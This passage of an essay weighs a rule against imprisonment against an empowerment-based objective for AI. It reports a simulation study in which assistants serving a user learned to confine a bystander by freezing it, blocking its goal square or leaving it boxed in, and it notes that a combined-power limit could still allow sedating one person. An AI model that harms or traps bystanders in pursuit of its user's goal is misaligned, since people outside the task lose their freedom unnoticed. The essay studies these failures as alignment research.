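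A rule against imprisonment normally doesn't depend on adding up other people's gains. Jalloh's curfew was unlawful even if it made other people's lives easier. Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights to defend strong protection for the weakest, but in their system this protection comes from a number that somebody can lower.

The AI might also combine the scores correctly but leave some people out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this by simulating a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant learned by trial and error to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. It got no reward for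 helping or harming the bystander.

The researchers then measured how much the bystander's moves affected where it ended up three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence than it would have beside an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant increased the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: assistant inferred the user's goal |
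|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96 per cent is the most striking result. An assistant that had inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant that increased the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculations were already based on the bystander moving at random.

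The lower figures are harder to interpret. If the bystander lost influence in 43 per cent of layouts, then in the other 57 per cent it had at least as much influence as it would have had beside a random assistant. The comparison may also understate the bystander's loss in the last row, since a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. A comparison with no assistant would show more clearly what the bystander had lost.

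The layouts with the greatest losses show several ways to confine someone. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another, it arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in the gap. Elsewhere, the bystander began in a corner with a box blocking its way out. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

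A rule against imprisonment would forbid freezing the bystander, and probably building a barrier around it. The rule might not require the assistant to move a box that was already trapping the bystander, since the assistant had not trapped anyone. An objective based on options would give the assistant a reason to move the box, provided the bystander's options counted. This is an advantage over a prohibition alone, because a trapped person needs help regardless of who trapped them.

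Yang and colleagues tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which characters had to pick up a key before reaching their goals. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach fewer goals and the bystander to reach more.

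So including the bystander helped in about half the cases, but it left somebody else worse off. Yang and colleagues gave both characters equal weight, but point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. They also doubt that an assistant would know enough about every bystander to include them all. Their characters followed fixed routes to their goals and could not complain, move away or block the assistant in return, so the percentages are not estimates of what would happen in a real office or hospital.

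### Using the number as a limit

Heitzig and Potham mention a more cautious use for their measure. An AI with some other job could be limited to actions that are not expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. It would then have no reason to rearrange everyone's lives to raise the score. But it could still sedate one person if others gained enough power to make up for the loss.

Applying the limit to each person separately would stop that, but it would forbid far too much. An employer who hires one applicant takes an option from the others, and a shop that sells its last umbrella takes one from the next customer. An exception for small losses would also permit each of the landowner's road closures. And a fixed allowance would treat a person who has lost some options through ordinary competition the same as one who has lost as many because a guard will not let her out.

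To make that distinction, a designer would have to specify that the loss came from someone keeping a person in a place, against her will or without her knowledge, which brings back most of what "imprison" means. An inspector could still use the number to look for people whose options had fallen sharply since an AI began to manage their lives, and then find out why. The inspector could notice Maya if her attempts to leave kept failing, and a patient like Daniel if the calculation left out whatever happened while he slept. The inspector would still need the rule to know which of these losses the AI was forbidden to cause.
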